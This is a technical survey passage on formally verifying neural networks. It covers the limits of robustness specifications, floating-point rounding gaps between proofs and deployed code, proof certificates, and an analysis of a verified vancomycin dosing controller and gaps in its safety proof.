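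Some methods can certify a prediction while the system is in use, without needing a similar labelled example. A hospital could then send every scan without a certificate to a radiologist. The certifier in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) works this way, and a proof about its code rules out rounding errors in the certification step. The certificate shows that small changes to the input would not alter the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong.

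### What the proven regions leave out

No useful classifier can be robust everywhere. A boundary lies somewhere between any two images that it labels differently, and the classifier can't be robust for images close to that boundary. Verifiers therefore prove robustness around chosen images, and the regions they cover are tiny compared with the distances between real images.

Geng, Le and colleagues measured those distances on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. For every digit, the two most similar images are more than 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest ε used for MNIST in the 2021 verification competition. Proofs at that ε around all the training images would therefore cover none of the test images. One test image of a 1 is further from its nearest training image than a misclassified adversarial example is, so any region around that training image large enough to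 include the test image would also include the misclassified example, and the proof would fail.

*Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models* (2019) describes an ideal guarantee that would cover every real-life image of every category, along with every perturbation of each image. The paper replaces the real-life images with the output of a generative model, a program that turns random numbers into realistic images. The classifier must then have a high probability of correctly classifying a generated image and all its perturbations. This covers far more images, but the guarantee depends on how closely the generator matches reality.

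The reference labels can be wrong too. If a radiologist labels an X-ray showing a tumour as healthy and the network gives the same label, a robustness proof guarantees that the network will also classify every nearby image as healthy. The solver can't detect the mistake because it has no independent information about the patient.

Distance is also a poor measure of meaning. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn white pixels black at the edge of a stroke, which is close to the largest possible L∞ change, yet readers see the same digit. Conversely, an edit that changes what an image shows can be no larger than noise that doesn't. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. When they instead added random noise of the same L2 size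 to the original, the bird was still plainly visible.

A better distance would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With that distance, one could keep a single labelled example of each digit, give each new image the label of the nearest example, and always be right. Defining when two images look similar therefore runs into the same problem as the missing formula for "is a 7".

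### Small changes that alter the correct label

If a permitted change alters what an image shows, a robustness proof guarantees that the network will misclassify the changed image. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 on MNIST, then the only image dataset on which networks could withstand large changes.

For each of 100 test digits, their program found a similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then altered the test digit to resemble that image while staying within a set distance of the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them gave the digit the same new label.

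| Permitted change | Altered by | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (26 on average in successful cases) | program | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | program | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | program | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | hand | 88% |

They tested a network that had a robustness proof for changes of up to 0.4, using the images changed by no more than that. Its developers had proved that for at least 87% of the test set, the network's answer was correct and would stay the same under any such change. On the program's 100 images, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The proof was correct, but for many of these images the original label was no longer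 right.

A network can ignore changes that a person would see and still do well on ordinary tests. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white. On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white ignores any change smaller than 0.5 to such an image, so it is easy to prove robust to changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Changes of that size can add faint strokes or dim existing ones, which a person still sees. The test set contains no images altered this way, so the classifier's accuracy score doesn't reveal the problem.

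A distance of 0.4 is very large. At 0.5, a uniformly grey image would be within range of every possible image, so no classifier could be robust around both a 3 and a 5. Proofs at the competition's much smaller distances are less affected by this problem. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained to withstand changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often on the altered digits than an ordinary network did.

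Later work confirmed the trade-off and also found it in photographs. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained an MNIST network on attacked images until it withstood 88.9% of attacks instead of none. Its agreement with people on the hand-altered digits fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. When trained on both kinds of altered image, the network withstood 79% of attacks and agreed with people on 71% of the hand-altered digits, which improved the balance but did not eliminate the trade-off. They also found that the labels supplied by the 2020 program were unreliable. Retraining an ordinary network on those labels cut its accuracy on unaltered digits to 7.9%, compared with 95.0% when people supplied the labels.

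Bartoldson and colleagues studied CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03. Under attack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images. After three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label those 2,629, the team judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of the 727, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The team estimates that human accuracy on the whole attacked set would be about 90%, but this figure is rough because the only human raters were the three team members. The study used attacks, not proofs, but a classifier proved robust on all 10,000 images at this distance would have to keep the original labels even where they no longer fit.

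These changes are all small. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave the network's label the same, and notes that nobody yet knows whether robustness to small changes helps with these large ones.

The same flaw can produce false alarms, because a verifier reports a counterexample whenever the network changes its label, even if the new label is right. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, a 2025 workshop paper by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, sorts such reports into real and false ones. In one of its examples, the original image is labelled 0 but also resembles a 6, and the network labels a slightly altered version 6. An expert who accepts both readings would not call this an error.

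Human experts could not check thousands of images, so the team used a panel of nine other networks for MNIST and accepted any label that at least three of them gave. The researchers checked the panel's results by hand for one network per dataset, with ε = 0.03. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN had found 695 counterexamples, and the panel marked 48 of them as false alarms. The hand check rejected 13 of those and added 44 others, for a total of 79 (11%, although the paper reports 12.86%). On CIFAR-10, 35 of 615 counterexamples were false alarms. The researchers therefore judged most of the counterexamples at this distance to be real misclassifications.

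They also changed the specification to accept any label the panel gave to the original image. On the same MNIST network, false alarms fell to 22 of 682 and proofs rose from 294 to 307. But this guarantee is weaker. If the panel finds both 4 and 9 plausible for the original, the specification lets the network output 9 anywhere in the region, even on an altered image that is plainly a 4.

### Specifications taken from the network's own neurons

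Geng, Le and colleagues used the network's internal state instead of the distance between images. They ran all the training images of a digit through the network and recorded which ReLU neurons were on and which were off. The digit's activation pattern lists each neuron that was in the same state for at least 99% of those images, along with that state. An input follows the pattern if every listed neuron is in its listed state. The other neurons can be on or off.

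They then used a solver to check whether any input follows the pattern for 1 but gets a different label. It found none, so every image that follows the pattern is classified as a 1. The pattern also simplifies the search, because it fixes each listed neuron as on or off, so the solver doesn't have to check both cases.

This pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, while the regions around the training images cover none. For an 8, the figure is 71%. A looser pattern, which lists only the neurons that are in the same state for every training image of a 1, covers 99% of the test images, but it is too loose for the proof to succeed.

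An image that follows the pattern for 1 is certain to get the label 1, but it may not show a 1. Geng, Le and colleagues give the example of a test image that follows their verified pattern for 1 but has the reference label 7. Their table of counts lists no such image for the 99% pattern, so the example may come from a looser one. Across all ten digits, the table lists 24 test images that follow the 99% pattern of a digit other than their own label. Geng, Le and colleagues argue that such images also look like the other digit to people, so the reference labels may be wrong. A solver can't determine whether the label or the network is wrong, because the pattern comes from that same network.

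In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) enlarged the proven regions by shortening the patterns. Their basic method removes one neuron at a time and uses a solver to check whether the proof still holds. If it does, the method leaves the neuron out. They also applied the method to a small network that classifies breast-cancer data with 95.6% accuracy.

| Class | Neurons in the pattern, before and after | Test cases covered, before and after |
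|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 751 → 480 | 71.5% → 98.8% |
| Digit 1 | 745 → 491 | 70.1% → 98.6% |
| Breast cancer data, label 0 | 102 → 31 | 81.4% → 95.3% |
| Breast cancer data, label 1 | 93 → 32 | 80.3% → 94.4% |

The digit 0 result took 751 solver calls, while a version that samples neurons at random reached 93.0% coverage with 33 calls. Neither is feasible for VGG-19, a large photograph classifier, because the solver can't complete a single such proof on it. Coverage also doesn't measure accuracy, because the network is guaranteed to classify a malignant sample as benign if the sample follows the pattern for the benign class. Shorter patterns cover more of the correct cases but can also include more of these misclassified ones.

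### Medical images

In medical imaging, differences in exposure or scanner calibration tend to change many pixels together. In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam compared independent pixel noise with a brightness shift, which adds the same amount to every pixel. They tested small networks on chest X-rays and skin images reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. The networks classified about 83% of the chest X-rays and 70% of the skin images correctly, and the researchers ran verification only on correctly classified images.

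For one chest X-ray network, 80 solver runs found 23 counterexamples under brightness shifts, and another 80 found one under noise. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures, but they tested the X-rays with brightness shifts of 5 and 10 steps out of 255 and noise of only 1 and 3 steps. Every brightness shift is also a permitted pattern of noise of the same size, so a proof against noise of 10 steps would cover all brightness shifts of up to 10. This is also consistent with the runway classifier being more vulnerable to noise.

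A separate brightness specification is useful because it leaves out unrealistic noise patterns. A network that fails on noise of 10 steps may still pass on brightness shifts of 10 steps, which may matter more to a clinic. Most verification pipelines take separate limits for each pixel, but engineers can specify a brightness shift by adding a layer in front of the network that takes the size of the shift as its input. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes this approach for bias fields, smooth variations in brightness across an image that are common in MRI scans. The solver then searches over 16 numbers instead of thousands of pixel values. However, the competition used CIFAR-10 photographs rather than scans.

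Real scans are much larger than 28 × 28 pixels, and clinicians often want the network to outline an organ or lesion by labelling every pixel. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report in *NNV3* that exact verification fails on such tasks. For lung X-rays, their tool instead runs the network on a sample of altered images and computes a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. The guarantee covers most images drawn in the same way as the sample, but an attacker may pick one it does not cover.

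Doctors may also rely on how confident the network is. Local robustness allows the confidence to fall from 99% to 51% as long as the label stays the same. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. *CalCErt* (2026) takes a first step towards certifying that networks for medical images stay calibrated even when someone alters the images.

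X-rays differ between hospitals in many ways that noise and brightness shifts don't describe. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam list contrast, blur, changes in geometry and artefacts such as markers on the skin as future work. With enough effort, engineers could write specifications for some of these. Differences between patients are harder to specify, because an X-ray of an older patient with more advanced disease is not a small change to another patient's X-ray.

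Hospitals can differ in ways that no single image shows, such as how common a disease is. Suppose a network detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. Its positive results are right 90% of the time in a hospital where half the X-rays show pneumonia, but only about 32% of the time where 5% do, even though the network and its robustness proofs are the same. A clinical model can fail at a new hospital for this kind of reason, and detecting the failure requires testing the model on patients from that hospital whose diagnoses are already known.

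## The verified network and the program that runs

As with the water pump, most proofs are about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the device that runs it rounds almost every result. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the implementation gap. The exact and rounded outputs usually agree to several decimal places, but they can differ enough to break a guarantee.

### How the order of a sum changes its result

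Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits, and double precision keeps 53. Single precision can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but just above that it can represent only the even ones.

In single precision, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 falls between two representable numbers and rounds down to 2²⁴. Double precision can represent 2²⁴ + 1 exactly, so the result is 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the program subtracts first, computing 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. A neuron often adds hundreds of products, and there are more than 34 million ways to add even ten numbers two at a time.

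Rounding can make a program violate a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that a single-precision program returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but 0.93749994 for an x about 0.000003 larger. Single-precision numbers are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it, so for the larger x, the sum x + 1 rounds up far enough to make the quotient smaller.

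### Theoretical and practical soundness

Developers of verifiers have long had to deal with rounding in the verifier's own calculations. Interval methods do this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which keeps the exact answer between them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce.

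For the sum above, an interval verifier that works from left to right in single precision puts 2²⁴ + 1 between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and the final result between 0 and 2. Those bounds contain both the exact answer, 1, and the program's answer, 0. A verifier that subtracts first never rounds, so it proves that the result is at least 1. That bound holds for the exact sum, but a device that adds from left to right in single precision outputs 0.

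The guarantee holds again if the verifier follows the device's exact order of operations, with the same precision and rounding rule. At every step, the device's rounded result then lies between the verifier's rounded-down and rounded-up bounds, so the final output does too.

If a device can add numbers in any order, a verifier has to find the order that gives the smallest output for a safe lower bound and the order that gives the largest for an upper bound. Szász and colleagues proved that an interval verifier that picks the wrong order can miss a possible output. They also proved that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find the extreme orders, and they suspect that finding them is NP-hard.

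The order does vary on parallel hardware. Graphics processors split a long sum among many units and often add the partial sums in whatever order the units finish. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) repeated one sum of 1,000 terms 1,000 times on the same processor. The exact answer was 0, but the results fell up to about 0.9 billionths above or below it. Other programs running on the processor also affected the order. ONNX, the file format that verifiers read, doesn't specify an order. Cordeiro and colleagues also note that some software switches between algorithms for the same layer.

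### Networks built to expose the gap

Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations on digit classifiers built to work normally in some computing environments and get almost everything wrong in others. One classifier was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% accurate in single precision. Another had the same two accuracies on a single graphics processor, depending on whether the program processed images one at a time or in batches of ten.

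A configuration passed a test if it did not certify the classifier as robust on any of 100 test images. All ten configurations failed the precision test and the hardest of three ordering tests. All ten passed the easiest ordering test and four passed the middle one, though Szász and colleagues attribute those four passes to luck, because the methods do not guarantee them.

The verifiers had no information about where the classifiers would run, so these failures show that a "proved" verdict does not hold on every device, though it may still hold on the particular device an engineer plans to use. In the hardest ordering test, the bad behaviour appeared in none of the eight environments tried, although other orders of addition would trigger it. The result matters most to a hospital or airline that buys a network from a supplier it does not fully trust.

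### How often ordinary networks are affected

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, provides the best comparison between accident and design. Murray tested the formally verified certifier described in the previous section, which does its own calculations in exact arithmetic but assumes that the network does too. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray searched within the usual distance of each certified test image for an image that the single-precision program would label differently. The search found none. Murray did find false certificates for these networks, but they were for distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in practice.

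Murray then altered the three networks, which lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points. The same search now refuted 24 of the certificates for handwritten digits (0.25%), 204 for pictures of clothing (2.5%) and 370 for colour photographs (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss cases. The certifier can't distinguish the altered networks from the ordinary ones, because they behave almost identically in exact arithmetic.

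Ordinary networks pass because their rounding errors are tiny and most certificates have some slack. Verifiers with tighter bounds leave less slack. Jia and Rinard found false guarantees from two such verifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), but only by searching for images that barely qualified for a proof. The water pump's proof has no slack, but rounding would not matter if the pipe could take 5.01 litres per minute.

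Other evidence comes from replaying counterexamples. Manino and colleagues translated some competition networks into C code and reran the known counterexamples for 208 false properties. For two of the properties, about 1%, none of the counterexamples worked in the C version. This rate measures only false alarms. The researchers had no way to recheck the "proved" verdicts and took them on trust. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some tools gave outputs for their counterexamples that differed from what the organisers' software computed for the same inputs. The organisers ignored the reported outputs and recomputed them all.

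Variable ordering may matter more for graph neural networks, which process data such as links between documents and often rely on sums with no set order. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that standard tests can overestimate robustness by up to 4.6% if they ignore such machine-level effects. Only inputs close to a decision boundary are at risk, and the wrong label may appear as rarely as once in a thousand identical runs, so repeated testing can easily miss it. (Two of the researchers work for Groq, which makes an alternative to graphics processors.)

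None of these studies sampled networks in use, so the overall rate is unknown. The evidence suggests that accidental failures are rare when a property holds by a clear margin, and that a proof over the real numbers gives little protection against someone who tampers with the weights.

### Allowing for rounding in the proof

A verifier can bound rounding errors without knowing the order of operations. In a sum of n numbers, each number passes through at most n − 1 additions, and rounding multiplies the result of each addition by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. The total error is therefore at most (1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 times the sum of the numbers' absolute values. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the error is at most about 4, so the result lies between about −3 and 5 in any order. These bounds are loose, but they include both 0 and 1, the results that different orders give.

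Murray extends this idea through all the layers of a network. Let m be the winning label's lead over another label in the network's scores, and L the most that this lead can change per unit of change in the image. The new certifier accepts an image only if, for every other label,

m > L·ε + E

where ε is the permitted distance and E bounds the rounding errors at the original image and at any image within ε of it. The old check left out E. Because the new one demands a larger lead, it certifies fewer images:

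| Test images | ε | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for rounding | Same, with measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Colour photographs | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The results in the last column use an extra run in double precision to measure part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case. Each check takes milliseconds on a laptop. The new certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found. It certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual distances, or in 16-bit precision, where rounding errors are much larger. The method assumes that the device rounds each operation separately, so it does not yet cover chips that fuse several operations into one.

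### Verifying the code

Another option is to verify the program itself with tools engineers already use on ordinary software. These tools follow the order of operations in the source code and model floating-point arithmetic directly. In principle, this removes errors from rounding, ordering and translating the network into code. The proof still depends on the compiler and the chip carrying out the arithmetic as the code specifies.

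The tools are not ready for practical use. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes of processor time per program, the tools were right on 11% of the programs on average, wrong on 3% and inconclusive on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also reported 121 nonexistent bugs. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten faulty programs safe. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones.

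Size was the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but only 3% and 0% of those in the two groups of networks from the verification competition. Progress has also been uneven. ESBMC went from ten wrong answers in its 2025 version to none in its 2026 version, but the number of problems it solved fell from 231 to 114.

### Fixed-point arithmetic and fixed ordering

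Engineers can also switch the device to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as an integer with a set scale, such as thousandths. Adding integers is exact as long as the total fits the format, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in every order. Rounding then happens only at known steps, such as rescaling after a multiplication.

Converting a network to small integers loses some precision and changes its outputs, so a proof about the original network does not automatically apply to the converted one. One solution is to bound the change and check that the original proof has enough margin to absorb it. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, computed such bounds for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. For the two smallest input ranges they tested, their bounds were about 70–85% narrower than those of an earlier tool and took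 65–80% less time to compute.

Verifying the integer network directly can be very hard in the worst case, but floating point may be harder. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) traces the difference to addition. In fixed point, each digit of a sum depends only on the matching digits and a carry, whereas floating-point numbers must be aligned before they are added. The paper proves that verification needs at most polynomial memory in the size of the problem when the floating-point exponent has a fixed width, but leaves the general case open.

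A device that always adds in the same order can keep using floating-point arithmetic. Interval methods are then sound in practice, provided the verifier uses exactly the same order, precision and rounding rule. However, the device can no longer add partial sums as soon as they are ready, and the engineers have to document details that software libraries often don't expose. The proof covers only that configuration, so a new chip, library version or batch size may require a new proof.

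### Proofs that another program can check

Unlike these measures, a proof certificate protects against bugs in the verifier, such as those the 2026 competition exposed. The verifier outputs its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check, so nobody has to trust the verifier.

For ReLU networks, the certificate is a tree of on and off cases with a short piece of arithmetic for each. In the pump example, consider the case where the first ReLU is on and the second is off. There f = 2x − 2 and x ≤ 3, and a counterexample would need f > 5. The certificate for this case consists of three multipliers, 1, 2 and −1, which combine the constraints:

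1·(f − 5) + 2·(3 − x) − 1·(f − 2x + 2) = −1

If a counterexample existed, the first term would be positive, the second at least zero and the third exactly zero, so the total could not be −1. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker only has to do the arithmetic and confirm that the tree covers every case.

The checker could have bugs too. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues address this with a checker written in a language that also supports proofs about programs. They proved that if it accepts a certificate, no counterexample exists. It uses exact arithmetic, so the check has no rounding errors. It accepted all 456 certificates they tried, for networks with 137 and 32 ReLUs. On average, finding a proof took five to six seconds and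 checking it took about 25 seconds. The older, unverified checker took at most 0.03 seconds on average.

Smaller certificates take less time to check. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed unnecessary steps, which made proofs 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%, but added 7–20% to the time needed to find the proofs. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a common format based on exact fractions, so that one checker could serve many solvers. *TorchLean* (2026) instead rebuilds the verifier's methods inside the proof assistant Lean. It includes interval bounds that are proved sound, but its version of the full search used by α,β-CROWN was still unfinished. A certificate for a query over the real numbers also depends on that query's assumptions, so the rounding on the device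 still needs a separate bound.

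## A vancomycin dosing controller with a safety proof

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for serious infections, including those caused by MRSA, a form of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists many other antibiotics. A dose that is too low fails to stop the infection, but an overdose can injure the kidneys and so slow the drug's removal, because the kidneys clear it from the blood.

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to choose vancomycin doses and proved that, in their model of the body, the drug's level in the blood never rises above a set limit, however many doses the network gives. Dosing is a closed loop, because each dose changes the level that the network reads before choosing the next. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), by an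 overlapping team, describes the same controller. Like VerSAILLE, the method splits the problem into a proof about the physical process and a check of the network. VerSAILLE joins the two parts with a pen-and-paper proof, whereas here software transfers the property from one to the other.

### The network and the model of the patient

The network has five inputs, two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs, and one output, the dose. The proof covers these inputs:

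| Input | Declared input range |
|---|---|
| Vancomycin level in the blood | 0 to the limit |
| Body temperature | 36.5 to 40 °C |
| White blood cells | 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre |
| Age | 18 to 89 years |
| Weight | 50 to 100 kg |

The network learned to imitate a hand-written rule that chose a dose every 12 hours for 50 simulated patients over 24 days. This gave it about 2,400 decisions to train on. The simulation includes equations for fever and white blood cells, but the safety proof uses only the equation for the drug.

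That equation is the environment model. It treats the body as a single well-mixed container, which pharmacologists call a one-compartment model. The patient swallows a dose D, the gut absorbs it, and the body removes the drug at a rate proportional to its level. After t hours, the dose adds this much to the level in the blood:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ is the absorption rate, kₑ is the elimination rate, and V is the volume of distribution, the amount of fluid in which the drug appears to be dissolved. The level rises at first, peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), and then falls. Putting that time into the equation shows that the peak is proportional to the dose. It equals k·D, where

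k = (1/V)·(kₐ/kₑ)^(−kₑ/(kₐ − kₑ))

Suppose kₐ is 1 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour and V is 50 litres, which are round numbers rather than a real patient's values. The concentration from a dose then peaks after about 2.6 hours, and each 100 mg adds at most 1.55 mg per litre.

### How much the next dose may add

If the level is c when the network chooses a dose f(c), the blood has room for C_safe − c more, where C_safe is the limit. The dose is safe if its peak fits into that room:

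c + k·f(c) ≤ C_safe

The network has to satisfy this property. With an illustrative limit of 20 mg/L and 10 mg/L already in the blood, the largest dose that passes is 10 × 50 / 0.774, or about 646 mg. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary because it adds the new dose's peak to the old level as if the old level stayed constant. In the model, the old level falls while the new dose is being absorbed, so the total peaks at about 18 mg/L.

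The property concerns a single decision. Sirman and colleagues extend it to any number of doses by induction, the same kind of argument used in the car-following example.

The property guarantees that the first dose is safe. When each later dose is given, the current level, c, is still within the limit. The theorem requires the interval between doses to be at least as long as a dose takes to peak, so every earlier dose has passed its peak and its contribution to the level can only decline. The new dose adds at most k·f(c), which is no more than the gap between c and the limit. The total therefore stays within the limit until the following dose, when the same argument applies. The illustrative patient easily meets the timing requirement, with doses 12 hours apart and a peak after 2.6 hours.

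### How three programs share the proof

The solver can't handle the exponentials or the induction, and the network's thousands of weights are too many for a proof by hand. Sirman and colleagues therefore use three programs.

Marabou, an SMT solver that succeeded Reluplex, checks the network. It accepts only linear constraints, but k is fixed for a given patient, so the property is linear in the network's input and output. Rocq, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof written by people, handles everything else in about 1,200 lines. The third program, Vehicle, keeps the specification in one file, translates it into queries for Marabou, and exports the same property to Rocq.

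Keeping a single specification guards against proving one thing about the network and assuming another about the patient. A slip in Daggitt and colleagues' paper shows how easily that could happen. The exported Rocq file has an absorption rate of 4.5 and an elimination rate of 3.5, but the printed solver command swaps them. This is probably a misprint. If the solver had used the swapped values, it would have underestimated every peak by 22% and accepted doses up to 29% too large. Vehicle should prevent such a mismatch because it stores the parameter values with the solver's verdict and exports both.

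The formula for k contains irrational numbers, which Vehicle can't represent. The engineers instead supply fractions just above and just below the exact values, and the specification combines them so that any approximation error raises the estimated peak. Rocq then checks that the fractions bracket the exact values. In the exported example, the approximation raises the estimated peak by about 0.1%.

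Sirman and colleagues need another workaround because Marabou can't handle strict inequalities. To prove that the total is at most the limit, Marabou would have to search for a total strictly greater than the limit. The researchers instead prove that the total is strictly less than the limit, so that a counterexample is any total greater than or equal to it. For the same reason, they have to prove that the dose is greater than zero, although they originally wanted to prove only that it is at least zero.

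These two stricter conditions contradict each other when the level is exactly at the limit, because then no positive dose is safe. The specification therefore treats the top 1% of the range separately. There the network must output a dose below a threshold, 0.001 in the exported file, which counts as zero. A Rocq proof shows that the modified properties imply the original one. The workaround withholds little of the drug, at most 13 mg for the illustrative patient. The program that runs the pump must discard doses below the threshold, because the proof assumes it does.

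Rocq does not check Marabou's result, because the exported file states the network's property as an axiom. A bug in Marabou or Vehicle could therefore lead Rocq to accept a false theorem about the patient. Sirman and colleagues list this as a limitation and want Vehicle to export proof certificates in future.

### When the patient differs from the model

Sirman and colleagues describe the method as general across patients. This is true of the Rocq proof, which holds for any positive volume and any two different positive rates. But Marabou checks the network for one set of these constants at a time, and the network does not take them as inputs. The same network may be safe for one patient and unsafe for another, so each new set of constants needs a new check.

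The constants can also change during treatment. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's label for an injectable vancomycin (*Highlights of Prescribing Information*), the blood level halves in 4 to 6 hours in patients with normal kidney function and in 7.5 days in patients with none. The drug itself can cause acute kidney failure.

The next table shows what happens in the illustration if the patient has 10 mg/L in the blood, receives the 646 mg that the property allows, and differs from the model in one respect. The limit is still 20 mg/L.

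| Patient | Highest total level |
|---|---|
| As modelled | 18.0 mg/L |
| Kidney failure cuts elimination from 0.1 to 0.02 per hour | 21.2 mg/L |
| Volume is 25 litres instead of 50 | 27.9 mg/L |
| Nurse infuses the dose into a vein over one hour | 21.3 mg/L |

The volume matters most here, and it varies widely. The label gives 0.3 to 0.43 litres per kilogram, so it can be 15 litres in a 50 kg patient and 43 litres in a 100 kg patient. The simulation that produced the training data adjusted the volume for age and weight, but the verified property uses one fixed volume because letting it vary with weight would make the property non-linear.

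As a precaution, engineers can run the check with the smallest volume and slowest elimination they expect, because a smaller volume or slower elimination always gives a higher peak. The result then covers every patient with a larger volume or faster elimination, provided the interval between doses is long enough for each of them. However, those patients get a lower dose than they otherwise would. Checking the illustrative network at an elimination rate of 0.02 reduces the largest dose at 10 mg/L from 646 to 542 mg.

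Without this precaution, a change in the kidneys can also take the drug level out of the declared input range. Starting with no drug in the blood, the property allows a first dose of 1,292 mg. If elimination then drops to 0.02 per hour, the level peaks at about 23.8 mg/L and is still 20.7 mg/L when the next dose is due. The solver checked the network only for levels up to 20 mg/L, so the proof does not cover the dose it would choose. One line of ordinary code that stops all dosing while the level is above 20 mg/L would cover this case.

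The constants in the exported file don't describe a realistic patient either. The volume is 10, the limit is 30 and the interval between doses is 2, all without units. If the interval stands for the 12 hours used in training, the constants imply a half-life of about 1.2 hours, a quarter of the label's typical value. *Vancomycert* expresses the drug level in millimoles per litre, but 30 millimoles of vancomycin weigh about 43 grams, so the limit would be nearly 700 times the level just after a normal infusion. Presumably the 30 means milligrams per litre, but Marabou receives only the number, so it can't detect a wrong unit.

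### Drug in the blood before the first dose

The theorem allows the patient to start with any drug level up to the limit, as might happen after a transfer from another hospital, but its definition of the total level leaves out the drug already in the patient's body. The formula, like the Rocq definition, adds up the contributions of a list of doses that begins with the first dose the network gives. The starting level is used only as the network's input for choosing that first dose. Daggitt and colleagues' version of the proof confirms this reading, since it begins with no doses and always takes the level at that point to be zero.

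Neither paper discusses the consequence, which appears at the second dose. Suppose the illustrative patient starts with 18 mg/L:

1. The network reads 18 and may give at most 129 mg. The true total stays below 20 mg/L.
2. Twelve hours later, 5.4 mg/L of the original drug and 0.9 mg/L from the first dose remain, so the true level is 6.3 mg/L. The theorem's running total is only 0.9 mg/L.
3. Given an input of 0.9, the property allows a second dose of about 1,236 mg. The true total then rises to about 24 mg/L.

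The theorem still holds for the quantity it defines, because the doses alone never exceed 20 mg/L, but that quantity isn't the amount of drug in the patient.

In this model, elimination is proportional to the drug level, so the level is exactly the sum of the contributions from separate doses. Both papers say that their total overestimates the real level, because the body eliminates more drug when the level is higher. An overestimate might have made up for the missing drug, but this model doesn't provide that margin.

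The gap is easy to close. If the network takes the measured level, 6.3 mg/L, as input, it may give at most 886 mg, and the true total stays within the limit. The induction still works as long as the patient is not still absorbing an earlier dose, because the drug in the blood at the start then only declines. Adding the term c·e^(−kₑt) to the paper's total, where c is the starting level, would cover this case formally.

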